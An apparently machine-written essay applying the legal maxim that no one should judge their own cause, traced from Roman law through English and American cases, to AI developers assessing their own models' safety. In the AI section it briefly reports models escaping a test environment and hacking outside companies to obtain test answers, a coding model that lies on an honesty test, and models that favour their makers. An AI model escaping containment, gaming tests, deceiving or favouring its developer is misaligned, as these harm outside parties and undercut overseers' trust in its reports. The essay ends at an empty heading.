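# Nemo iudex in causa sua and AI developers as judges of their own safety

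## The rule against judging one's own cause, from Roman law to modern courts

*Nemo iudex in causa sua* is a Latin maxim, usually translated as "no one is judge in their own cause". Lawyers use it for the rule that a person who stands to gain or lose from a decision should not make it. The maxim bears on artificial intelligence because frontier developers judge the safety of their own models. These are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each writes its own safety framework, a document listing the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the steps it commits to taking if a model has them. It then runs the tests, or pays someone else to run them, and decides whether to release the model. Its finding that the model is safe enough, or that it has kept to its framework, is a self-assessment. Because the company also makes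 its money from releasing models, critics complain that developers are "grading their own homework". Judges and jurists have dealt with versions of that complaint since antiquity. They have had to decide what counts as one's own cause, whether honesty is a defence, and whether a legislature can permit what the maxim forbids.

### Roman and medieval sources

In 376 the emperors Valens, Gratian and Valentinian sent a decree to Gracchus, the prefect of Rome. The emperors ruled that no one should be his own judge or lay down the law for himself, because it is very unfair to give anyone licence to pass sentence in his own affair. Justinian's lawyers put the decree in his Code, the sixth-century collection of imperial laws, at 3.5.1. LombardPress' *Ne quis in sua causa iudicet vel sibi ius dicat* gives the Latin text.

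An older text of the same decree, from the Theodosian Code of 438, contains a fuller argument. Greco (2025) quotes it in *'Nullus idoneus testis in re sua intelligitur'*, a study of the Roman ban on testifying in one's own case. The emperors reasoned that because the law already stopped people from giving evidence in their own affairs, it would be quite wrong to let them judge those affairs.

Greco doubts that the ban on testimony was very old. In earlier Roman civil trials, witnesses came largely to vouch for their side, and nobody expected them to be detached. The second-century jurist Gaius thought that even the heir could lawfully witness the will that benefited him, but advised against relying on this. Greco connects the stricter rule with a later procedure that gave officials more control of the trial and the parties less. If that is right, the decree of 376 came out of a change in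 how Romans thought courts should find facts.

The Digest, Justinian's collection of extracts from the jurists, contains a second text. It is an opinion by the second-century jurist Julian, which survives because the later jurist Ulpian reported it. Julian held that if a litigant named the judge as his heir, the parties had to take another judge, because it is unfair for anyone to become judge of his own affair. An heir took over the dead man's claims along with his property, so the judge could have ended up ruling on a claim that had become his own.

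English lawyers had a similar rule by the Middle Ages. According to Yale's *Iudex in Propria Causa* (1974), they held that a judgment requires three separate persons, a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge. Yale thinks the common-law judges probably worked this out for themselves rather than copying it from Church law. They applied it narrowly, though. When someone objected in 1293 that a lord who heard a case in his own court would be both party and judge, the answer was that the court, not the lord, was the judge. In 1607 the King's Bench let a Newcastle judgment stand although the winning plaintiff had become mayor, because it was given by the court "and not by himself alone". Kinship did not disqualify a judge either. Sir Thomas More, as Lord Chancellor, heard a case to which his son-in-law was a party, and ruled against him. But a judge who was plainly a litigant could be punished. Chief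 Justice Holt recalled in 1698 that a mayor of Hereford had been jailed for hearing a case about his own property, even though the town's charter made him the only judge of its court.

### Dr Bonham's Case

The most cited English authority is a dispute about a medical licence. Thomas Bonham had a doctorate in medicine from Cambridge and began to practise in London in 1606. The College of Physicians controlled the profession there under a charter from Henry VIII, which Parliament had confirmed by statute. One clause barred anyone the College had not admitted from practising in or within seven miles of London, with a fine of a hundred shillings for each month of practice. Under another clause, the College elected four censors every year. They supervised the city's physicians and could punish bad practice with fines and imprisonment.

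The censors examined Bonham, judged his answers inadequate, fined him a hundred shillings and told him to stop practising. He continued, and when they summoned him again, he said that he would practise in London without asking for their permission and that they had no authority over university doctors like him. They sent him to prison, and he sued them for false imprisonment.

In 1610 Sir Edward Coke, Chief Justice of the Common Pleas, and two of his colleagues decided for Bonham. Much of the judgment, as Coke reported it in *Dr. Bonham's Case*, is a close reading of the charter. The court held that the censors could imprison a man for bad practice but not merely for practising without a licence. Coke also defended this distinction on moral grounds, arguing that bad medicine harms the patient's body, so it is reasonable to punish the offender's body, whereas a man who practises well without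 a licence does no such harm.

Coke's fourth reason, the one people remember, was that the censors could not be "Judges, Ministers, and parties" at once. They were judges because they gave sentence, ministers because they issued the summons, and parties because half of the forfeiture went to the College. Coke then cited the maxim. He named only the half share as an interest, but the College's members probably had another. They were Bonham's competitors, and every unlicensed doctor they drove out of London left more patients for them. Steve Sheppard, the modern editor of the report, reads the ruling as partly directed at the College's monopoly.

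Coke went further, writing that in many cases the common law controls Acts of Parliament, and that when an Act is against common right and reason the common law will "adjudge such Act to be void". Lawyers have argued ever since about whether he meant that judges could strike down legislation. The American jurist James Kent, in the nineteenth century, and several modern historians have read him as saying only that judges should interpret a statute to avoid an unreasonable result.

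Orth, in *Did Sir Edward Coke Mean What He Said?* (1999), takes the first side, with fairly strong evidence. Coke's successor, Sir Henry Hobart, wrote in 1615 that an Act making a man judge in his own case "is void in it self". By his own account, Coke had told King James three years before Bonham's Case that even a king was unfit to judge a case between himself and a subject, so he was willing to make such claims. Yale adds that Coke's own manuscript survives and that its wording is no weaker than the printed version. Orth concedes that the remark about the College's fines was not strictly necessary to the decision, because Bonham had sued over his imprisonment, not the fine.

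In 1701 Sir John Holt, Chief Justice of the King's Bench, called Coke's opinion "a very reasonable and true saying" and held that an Act making the same person both party and judge would be void. Sir William Blackstone disagreed in his *Commentaries* of the 1760s, writing that if Parliament clearly enacted such a law, no court had the power to defeat it.

In England Blackstone's view prevailed. Orth attributes this to the Civil War and the Revolution of 1688, which left Parliament supreme and the courts unable to overrule it. But Blackstone kept the maxim as a guide to interpreting statutes. He took Coke's example of an Act that lets a man try all causes arising within his manor of Dale. If the lord of the manor is himself a party to a cause, Blackstone wrote, the judges should read the Act as not extending to it, because "it is unreasonable that any man should determine his own quarrel".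 Parliament may make someone judge in his own cause, but the courts will presume that it did not intend to unless it says so in express words.

### From parties to shareholders, fees and appearances

Bonham's censors were in effect parties to the case. Over the next four centuries, courts extended the maxim to people with less and less direct interests in the cases they decided. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule 2012), which attacks the maxim as a half-truth, describes this spread as a movement from core to periphery. The core case is a judge who is a named party. Cases further out involve a judge with money at stake, a judge whose friends or relatives have money at stake, and a judge whose ruling would enlarge the powers of the judiciary as a whole. The outermost case is a judge who may have no interest but appears to have one.

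The leading case on judges' financial interests is *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others*, which the House of Lords decided in 1852. A canal company had sued a landowner, William Dimes, and won before the Vice-Chancellor. Dimes appealed to the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, who owned shares in the company and upheld the decision. According to the House of Lords law report, *Dimes v. Grand Junction Canal (Proprietors of)*, the shares were worth several thousand pounds, and Dimes had not known about them.

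The Lords held that the shares disqualified Cottenham, meaning that he should not have sat, and they set his order aside. They did not ask how he had come to hear the case, or whether a reasonable person would have thought him biased. Lord Campbell said that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced Cottenham "in the remotest degree". It made no difference. Campbell wanted the maxim held sacred, and he wanted it to cover any cause in which a judge has an interest as well as those in which he is a party. (The same Campbell had written in 1849 that Coke's claim about void statutes "ought to have been laughed at". He evidently saw no conflict between mocking Coke on Parliament and enforcing the maxim on a Lord Chancellor.)

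Dimes gained little from his victory. In a further judgment, *Dimes v The Proprietors Of The Grand Junction Canal and Others*, Lord Brougham and Lord Campbell considered his appeal from the Vice-Chancellor afresh and dismissed it, reaching the same result as Cottenham. The Lords also let stand one formal step that only the Chancellor could take, under the rule of necessity, which allows a judge with an interest in a case to act when no disinterested judge is available.

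In *Tumey v. Ohio*, which the United States Supreme Court decided in 1927, the judge's pay depended directly on the verdict, whereas Cottenham's shares would have been worth something whichever way he ruled. Ohio let village mayors try people accused of breaking its Prohibition laws. The mayor of North College Hill convicted Ed Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and ordered him held until he paid. The mayor received $12 in costs on top of his salary, and would have received no costs if he had acquitted Tumey. Between May and December 1923 he made nearly $700 this way.

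Chief Justice Taft, writing for a unanimous Court, accepted that many mayors would not let $12 influence their judgment. But he held that the arrangement denied Tumey due process of law because it offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to convict on too little evidence. Taft also objected that part of each fine went to the village, whose finances were the mayor's responsibility, so the mayor would have had a motive to convict even without the fee. An interest can therefore disqualify a judge even if it belongs to an institution the judge runs. Orth points out that the Court cited Bonham's Case when it held the Ohio scheme void, thus applying Coke's doctrine to an American statute when it could no longer be used to void an English one. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), the Court extended the principle to a judge whose election campaign a litigant's chief executive had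 spent heavily to support.

In *R v Sussex Justices, Ex parte McCarthy* (1924), the King's Bench Division considered a conflict of interest involving a magistrates' clerk rather than a judge, in which no money had changed hands. The magistrates had convicted McCarthy of dangerous driving after a road collision. Their deputy clerk belonged to a firm of solicitors that was acting for the other driver in a claim for damages against McCarthy, and he went with the magistrates when they withdrew to consider their verdict. Counsel for the magistrates admitted that this might have been undesirable, but argued that it could not undo the conviction, since the clerk had taken no part in the discussion. The magistrates added that if anyone had objected at the start, they would have adjourned and asked for a clerk from a neighbouring division.

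The court quashed the conviction anyway. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted that the clerk had kept silent but held, in words lawyers still quote, that justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done". This ground is now called apparent bias, and it applies whether or not the judge is in fact biased. English courts ask whether a fair-minded observer who knew the facts would see a real possibility of bias.

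The House of Lords widened what counts as an interest in the second of its Pinochet decisions. In November 1998 five Law Lords held, by three to two, that Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, had no immunity from arrest and extradition to Spain. Amnesty International, which campaigned for his prosecution, had intervened in the hearing with its own counsel. It then emerged that Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, was an unpaid director and the chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled. Nobody alleged that he was actually biased, and he had no money at stake. A new panel set the decision aside that December and gave its reasons in January 1999. Its senior member, Lord Browne-Wilkinson, reasoned that a judge who helps to run an organisation closely allied with a party, and supports its cause, is in the same position as a judge who owns shares in the party. A third panel reheard the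 case and also found that Spain could seek Pinochet's extradition, but on far fewer charges.

Later in 1999, the English Court of Appeal set limits on disqualification in a group of appeals it heard together. Maitland Chambers' *Locabail (UK) Ltd v (1) Bayfield Properties Ltd (1999)* summarises the two rules the court set out. A judge with an interest in the outcome is automatically disqualified if the result could "realistically and directly" affect that interest. All other cases are treated as apparent bias and depend on the facts. In the Locabail appeal, the court did not disqualify a part-time judge whose law firm had acted against the husband of one of the litigants, because he had not known of it when it mattered. In another of the appeals, the court disqualified a part-time judge who had published articles strongly critical of insurance companies, and ordered a retrial of the injury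 claim he had decided.

### Beyond the courtroom

In 1787, James Madison extended the maxim from courts to legislatures in *Federalist No. 10*, an essay defending the proposed US Constitution. He gave the usual reason for it, that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". He argued that this is even more true of groups, and that much legislation amounts to judging between groups. When a legislature passes a law about private debts, for example, the members voting on it include both creditors and debtors, so they are "advocates and parties to the causes which they determine".

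Vermeule calls this usage at least doubly metaphorical, because the legislators are voting, not adjudicating, and their stake is indirect and may be collective. That seems fair. Madison argued for a republic so large, with so many competing interests, that no single one could easily command a majority. He did not propose to disqualify interested legislators, which would have emptied the chamber.

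The US Supreme Court also applied the maxim to an executive official in *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995). A woman had sued an American drug-enforcement agent over a car crash in Colombia. The Attorney General certified that the agent had been acting within the scope of his job, which in the circumstances would have ended the claim against him. The Court held that judges could review the certificate, partly because the Attorney General would otherwise be judge in her own cause. Vermeule finds this reasoning strained, since at most she was favouring other federal employees. The remedy was mild, since the Attorney General could still issue certificates but could no longer make them final.

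### Three reasons for the rule

Three arguments support the maxim, and they do not always lead to the same recommendation. Most people think first of accuracy, the argument that interest distorts judgment and so interested judges get more cases wrong. Madison thought that interest would certainly bias a judge and, "not improbably", corrupt him. Corrupt judges know the right answer and give another, while biased judges can weigh the evidence in good faith and still lean towards the answer that benefits them. A judge's honesty is therefore not a complete reply to the argument from accuracy. A judge truly unaffected by the interest would be, and Cottenham may have been one, but outsiders can rarely tell which kind of judge they have, and often the judge cannot either. Taft's test of the average man avoids this difficulty, because a court can assess the temptation in an arrangement without knowing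 what any particular judge was thinking.

Thomas Hobbes made a separate argument from fairness between the parties in *Leviathan* (1651), in a passage that both Yale and Vermeule quote. He first argued from accuracy that no one is a fit arbitrator in his own cause, because everyone is presumed to act for his own benefit. He then added that even if a man were perfectly fit, equity allows each party an equal benefit, and "if one be admitted to be Judge, the other is to be admitted also". If both disputants are judges, the quarrel continues, and Hobbes considered an unsettled quarrel a cause of war. The fairness argument applies in full even to an honest or infallible judge, because the objection is that one side has a power the other lacks. It applies only if there is another side, someone whose claims or safety the decision affects and who could ask why they should not be the judge instead.

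Public confidence is the reason behind Sussex Justices. People have to live with decisions they cannot check for themselves, and they have little reason to accept one from somebody who gains by it. Hobbes wrote that an arbitrator who stands to get profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory has taken "an unavoidable bribe", "and no man can be obliged to trust him". The arbitrator may have done nothing to seek the bribe and may never act on it, but the parties are still entitled to withhold their trust. Public confidence, like fairness, is therefore a reason for the rule even when the judge is honest. Its weakness is that it depends on what people know and believe. Dimes had no reason to distrust Lord Cottenham until he learned of the shares, and a judge with a well-hidden interest can keep the public's confidence without deserving it.

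## The argument that AI developers should not judge their own safety

People who make this argument about AI usually compare it to letting students grade their own homework. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) responds to a series of accidents that summer. OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, credit both companies for reporting the break-ins. But they object that the public knows about them only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that the companies building the models also evaluate them and decide which failures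 matter. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would bring in outside verifiers licensed by the government.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher borrows former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler's phrase about companies grading their own homework, and adds that they also write the standards they are graded against. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) write in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that "companies cannot credibly grade their own homework", any more than drug firms can approve their own drugs. Goldfarb and Hall work at Forum AI, which builds independent evaluations, so they have an interest in that conclusion. All of these writers argue from comparisons with auditors, aircraft makers and drug companies, rather than from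 the Latin maxim or the court decisions behind it.

The argument behind the slogan has five premises:

1. A developer decides questions in which other people have a stake: whether a model is safe enough, whether it has crossed a danger threshold, and whether the company followed its own safety framework.
2. The developer has a large interest in one answer.
3. Such an interest biases judgment, or at least leaves other people with no reason to trust it.
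4. A less interested and competent judge is available.
5. Using that judge is worth the cost.

If all five are true, the decision, or at least a check on it, belongs with somebody else.

The best case for letting companies police themselves is mainly an objection to the last two premises. Developers understand their systems better than outsiders do, and the technology changes faster than legislators can write rules for it. According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that technologists should therefore lead, and that California's AI safety law, SB 53, may be stronger for not prescribing what a safety framework must contain. A rule set too early could lock in the wrong tests. A company that writes its own framework can revise it as it learns, and because it publishes the framework, outsiders can complain when it falls short. Self-policing is also current American policy. Basu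 (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" when the leading companies signed a White House accord in September 2026.

Someone could accept all of that and still agree with the first three premises, because a developer might be both the most expert judge available and a biased one.

### A lab is not a court

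One objection to the first premise is that the maxim is a rule for judges, and nobody has sued or charged the developer. The developer is deciding whether to sell its own product, as a baker does when he inspects his bread, and in that sense everyone judges their own affairs. Vermeule's complaint that Madison had turned judging into a metaphor seems to apply here too.

A baker's opinion of his own bread settles very little, because an inspector can close his shop and bad bread mostly harms people who chose to buy it. When a developer decides that its model cannot help anyone build a new biological weapon, the people at risk if it is wrong include many who have never used the model. These people are the other party that the fairness argument requires, even though they have filed no claim. The developer's decision is not always final. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic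 to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. But the department acted after the release and under export-control powers, and its order was not an appeal against Anthropic's safety findings.

The objection has more force against some of the developer's decisions than others. Deciding whether a model is safe enough is largely a matter of how much risk to accept for how much benefit, which looks more like making policy than judging a case. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is closer to a court's work, since it requires a finding of fact under a written standard. Deciding whether the company followed its framework is closer still, because it means determining whether the company kept a promise, which SB 53 now makes a legal duty.

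Gallagher describes a dispute of this last kind. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework appeared to require any model with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it admitted it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear. As in a court case, there was a rule, an alleged breach and a defence, but here the party accused of the breach also decided what the rule meant.

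### Who decided that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold

Anthropic's November 2026 finding on biological weapons is a good example, partly because most people who have looked at it think it was probably right. The company had released one new model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and research organisations can apply for access to it.

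Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, covers help with known weapons, and Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having crossed it. The higher, CB-2, covers help with new weapons. In the system card for the previous model, Mythos 5.1 (the published document on its abilities and tests), Anthropic defined a CB-2 model as one that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier to developing such weapons.

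Anthropic wrote that threshold and changed it during 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. Whether the update made the test stricter or looser, Anthropic was changing a limit that its own next model would have to stay under.

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself, but outside specialists probed the model for weapons-related help, and outside organisations, including SecureBio and Dyno Therapeutics, helped to build the automated biology tests. Anthropic still had a lot to interpret in the results. For example, two chemistry experts thought the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four.

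Anthropic had teams tackle hard research problems with help from Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the main results. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two of the exercises, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

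Anthropic then weighed all this and decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. Such decisions have been getting harder. In June, Anthropic had called the same finding about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. To its credit, it restricted access to the riskiest biology research on both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 even though it had judged them to be below the threshold, so less depended on whether its findings were right.

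Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, but he criticizes Anthropic for not making clear what higher score would have changed its mind. Without a stated pass mark, nobody can show that Anthropic broke its own rule. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. An outsider in his position can check whether the conclusion fits the published numbers, but checking the numbers themselves is much harder because most of the human trials of Mythos 5.1 used a version the public does not get, with its safeguards against harmful requests removed.

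He also disputes the card's finding that the model is below the threshold for dangerously accelerating research. For Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's reasons had been that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress because of AI. Days before Mowshowitz wrote, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Research speed and progress are not quite the same thing, so the estimate does not prove Anthropic wrong. But when the evidence is this close to the threshold, it matters a great deal who decides. Outsiders can review such findings, as METR (2026) did with the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR published its opinion of both the text it first received and the changes it expected Anthropic to make, but the finding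 remained Anthropic's.

### The size of the interest

Few people would deny that developers have a financial interest in releasing models. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By comparison, Lord Cottenham's shares in the canal company were worth several thousand pounds.

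The maxim's force, though, depends on the consequences of the particular finding. Under Anthropic's original policy these could be serious, because the company would have had to stop if a model crossed a threshold before the right safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design that policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. If a finding now leads to extra safeguards rather than a halt, the pressure should be lower, but only because the company has weakened the rule.

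Defenders of self-policing can reply that developers also have an interest in being careful. An accident would bring lawsuits and drive customers away, and the people who run these companies would face any catastrophe along with everyone else. These interests do restrain developers, and may be enough for ordinary faults, but they are weaker for the rare disasters the thresholds address. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, however many people it harms, but it bears the whole cost of a delayed release immediately, while its competitors carry on.

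A company might also try to make the people who judge its safety internally more independent of its interests. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, examined OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on dangerous abilities and advises the company's leaders. He found that the chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, and that nothing in OpenAI's framework protected them from removal. The board, which was supposed to check the chief executive, depended on the group for its information. Caputo proposed board approval of appointments, protection from dismissal and a separate budget, modelled on agencies such as the Federal Reserve. These changes would reduce the personal interest of the people deciding, although Caputo thought some outside regulation would still be needed. As of mid-2026, OpenAI's leaders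 could still overrule the group.

### Does an interest bias judgment?

The third premise is about psychology, and good experimental evidence supports it. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a lawsuit, based on a real case in Texas, in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they had to negotiate a settlement. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what a judge would award, with a cash bonus for coming close to the figure a real judge had set.

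Both students in each pair had read the same pages and had a reason to be accurate, but the plaintiffs' guesses were on average about $18,500 higher than the defendants'. When other pairs read the file before learning which side they were on, the gap fell to about $7,000. Only 6% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs that knew their roles from the start.

The students were probably not bluffing, because their guesses were private and accuracy was rewarded. The effect of the timing suggests that knowing their side changed how they took in the evidence and led them to sincerely believe different things. This is the worrying kind of bias for AI developers, because honest staff would not notice it in themselves, and they know which side they are on before the first test begins. A standard such as "functionally substitute" also leaves a lot of room for this bias.

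It is uncertain how far the result applies to AI developers. The subjects were students haggling over small sums against an opponent. Safety staff at AI companies are specialists with reputations to protect, and some took the job because they were worried about the technology. These differences might well reduce the bias, but it would be a mistake to assume that they remove it.

Developers could have their models do some of the grading, and to some extent they already do. Anthropic's August risk report includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models favour the companies that made them. Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories, using 25 different prompts, and had other models score how favourable each answer was. On a scale where 1 would mean total favouritism,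 xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04, while Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's showed no significant favouritism. They also checked the scoring models, and found no sign that these marked answers differently when the story was about their own maker. This is mildly reassuring about models as graders, but the scoring models were marking comments on the news and did not know which company's model had written each answer, whereas a model reviewing its maker's safety case knows whose work it is.

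### What companies have done with their own rules

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent review of the companies' conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Most of the evidence came from the companies' own publications, and five of the nine also answered a questionnaire. No company got better than a C+. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did.

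The graders were not neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. After Pinochet, an English court might well have disqualified some of them. The institute also admits that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. These are good reasons to be careful with the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new documents.

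In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it could not make such a commitment alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". He may be right, since one company's pause might achieve little if the others kept going. The episode shows how strongly competition discourages a company from keeping a restrictive rule, so it is better evidence for the second premise than for the claim that Anthropic misreads its test results.

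Gallagher's other examples come closer to biased judging. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, on the grounds that the rule did not cover coding models. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. In February 2026 it released an upgraded version of its Deep Think system that scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. Google first said that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later said that further evaluations had confirmed the system was safe. Both companies interpreted their own rules in a way that allowed the release. However, Gallagher was looking for failures, so her examples cannot show how often this happens.

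Developers have also ruled against themselves. According to Gallagher, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI classified as "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute over safeguards by rating it lower. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for these chats for eleven months. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from very low to low.

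These cases are evidence that a developer's interest does not dictate every finding. A developer may publish a "High" rating partly to advertise how powerful its model is, but reporting a broken bioweapon filter is not good advertising.

They do less to show that outsiders should trust findings that favor a company. When a company admits a damaging fault, people have good reason to believe it, since it had little motive to invent the fault. That reason doesn't apply to a finding that a model is below the threshold, because a careful developer with a safe model and a biased developer with a dangerous one could publish the same conclusion. Sharing more of the underlying evidence would make it easier to tell the two developers apart, but at present outsiders see mostly what the company has selected. So even if Karnofsky is right that Anthropic never made an unreasonable call, the public has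 to take the word of someone who helped write the policy.

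## Whether a better judge exists, and at what cost

Disqualifying a biased judge helps only if someone better can hear the case. This is the central point of Adrian Vermeule's 2012 essay on the maxim, which he calls a misleading half-truth. He compares it to a house made mostly of doors because it has so many exceptions. The rule against killing has a few well-defined exceptions, such as self-defence, but Vermeule argues that the exceptions to the maxim include much of the American system of government. Legislators set their own pay, judges rule on the limits of their own powers, and agencies decide cases that they have investigated and brought themselves.

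Vermeule was writing about public law and did not apply his essay to AI. But the case against self-assessment assumes that a competent, less interested judge is available and that the benefits of using one outweigh the drawbacks. Vermeule's two grounds for departing from the maxim bear directly on these assumptions. He argues that sometimes every possible judge has an interest, and that sometimes the drawbacks of impartiality outweigh its benefits.

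### When every judge has an interest

In *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether it could overturn state courts' rulings on federal law. Opponents feared that federal judges would then decide the limits of their own power. Justice Joseph Story answered that the final decision "must rest somewhere". As Vermeule reads him, if the federal courts did not have the last word on their own jurisdiction, the state courts would have it on theirs, and would have just as much at stake. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has since argued more generally that, unless appeals go on forever, some institution has the last word, and in using it rules on whether its own view is acceptable.

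In other cases an impartial body is possible in principle, but politicians have reasons to undermine it. Arizona had an independent commission to draw its electoral districts, but in 2011 the governor and state senate fired its chair, whom the governor accused of favouring the other party.

Courts deal with the problem through the rule of necessity, which the House of Lords used in Dimes for the step that only the Lord Chancellor could take. Bayer (2007), in *The Rule of Necessity*, explains that American judges may hear a case despite an interest in it if virtually every other available judge has the same interest and nobody could otherwise hear it. In the words of a 1976 appeals court decision, "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." The usual example is a lawsuit by judges who think Congress has cut their pay, which the US Constitution forbids. Every federal judge who might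 hear such a case has money at stake.

Vermeule doubts that the rule is necessary. If nobody unbiased can hear a case, he writes, perhaps it should not go ahead, and the judges should look to the political process for protection. The best justification he finds is that these lawsuits stop politicians from using pay to punish judges, which benefits the public as well as the judges.

Necessity alone does not entitle an AI developer to judge whether its own model is safe. A developer might argue that somebody has to decide, and that everyone able to do so has some stake in the answer. But the rule of necessity applies when all the available judges share the same interest, and no outside evaluator has a developer's interest in releasing its model. Vermeule's doubt also matters here. If nobody trustworthy could judge a model, the developer could hold it back until somebody could, though that might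 be very expensive.

### What impartiality costs

The second ground applies when a less interested judge does exist. The example closest to the maxim's origins is *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), which concerned a state medical board much like the body Bonham had fought. The board could investigate doctors, charge them, decide the charges and suspend their licences. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because a ban on combining these roles would "bring down too many procedures" that were working well. Behind this reasoning is a worry about losing expertise, since people with a stake in a decision often have the best reason to learn about it, and a rule that removes them may also remove the people who know most.

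Letting an outsider decide can also make an institution less independent. At the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, Madison thought it would be "indecent" for members of Congress to set their own pay. But he opposed letting the states pay them, and Alexander Hamilton warned that "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." The Convention left Congress in charge of its own salaries.

The last drawback Vermeule discusses is a loss of motivation, or what Hamilton called energy. Presidents may pardon traitors, even ones who might be their own accomplices. Hamilton defended this because a prompt offer of pardon could end a rebellion, while a legislature would take too long to assemble.

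Vermeule concludes that citing the maxim never settles how to design an institution. One must also ask whether a less biased judge is possible and whether using one would be better overall. Even if self-dealing is a serious risk, moving the decision elsewhere is only one remedy. He describes others as substitute protections. For example, each house of Congress decides whether to expel its own members, but Madison persuaded the Convention to require a two-thirds vote so that a bare majority could not easily expel its opponents.

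Jennifer Page (2015), in *Many Men Are Good Judges in Their Own Case*, goes further and argues that being involved can make someone a better judge. She argues against John Locke, who thought that victims of crime would punish too harshly out of "passion and revenge" and therefore needed the state to judge for them. Page defends forms of restorative justice in which victims meet offenders and help to decide the sentence. The victim learns why the offender committed the crime, and the offender learns how it affected the victim. Page thinks that victims who take part are often more forbearing than Locke expected, and more humane than prosecutors who routinely bargain over such cases. She admits that some of the apparent benefits may come from self-selection, since only offenders who acknowledge their guilt take part.

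This is little help to AI developers, because Page trusts the people who suffered the harm to judge their own cases. If a model injured somebody, the developer would be in the offender's position, and Page's argument would favour giving the injured person a say. Locke's remarks on outsiders are more awkward for critics of self-assessment. He thought people would be too lax in judging other people's cases, out of "negligence, and unconcernedness". An auditor with nothing at stake might not look hard either, so a good outside judge needs a reason to find faults, such as a reputation to protect.

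### Governments, rivals and evaluators

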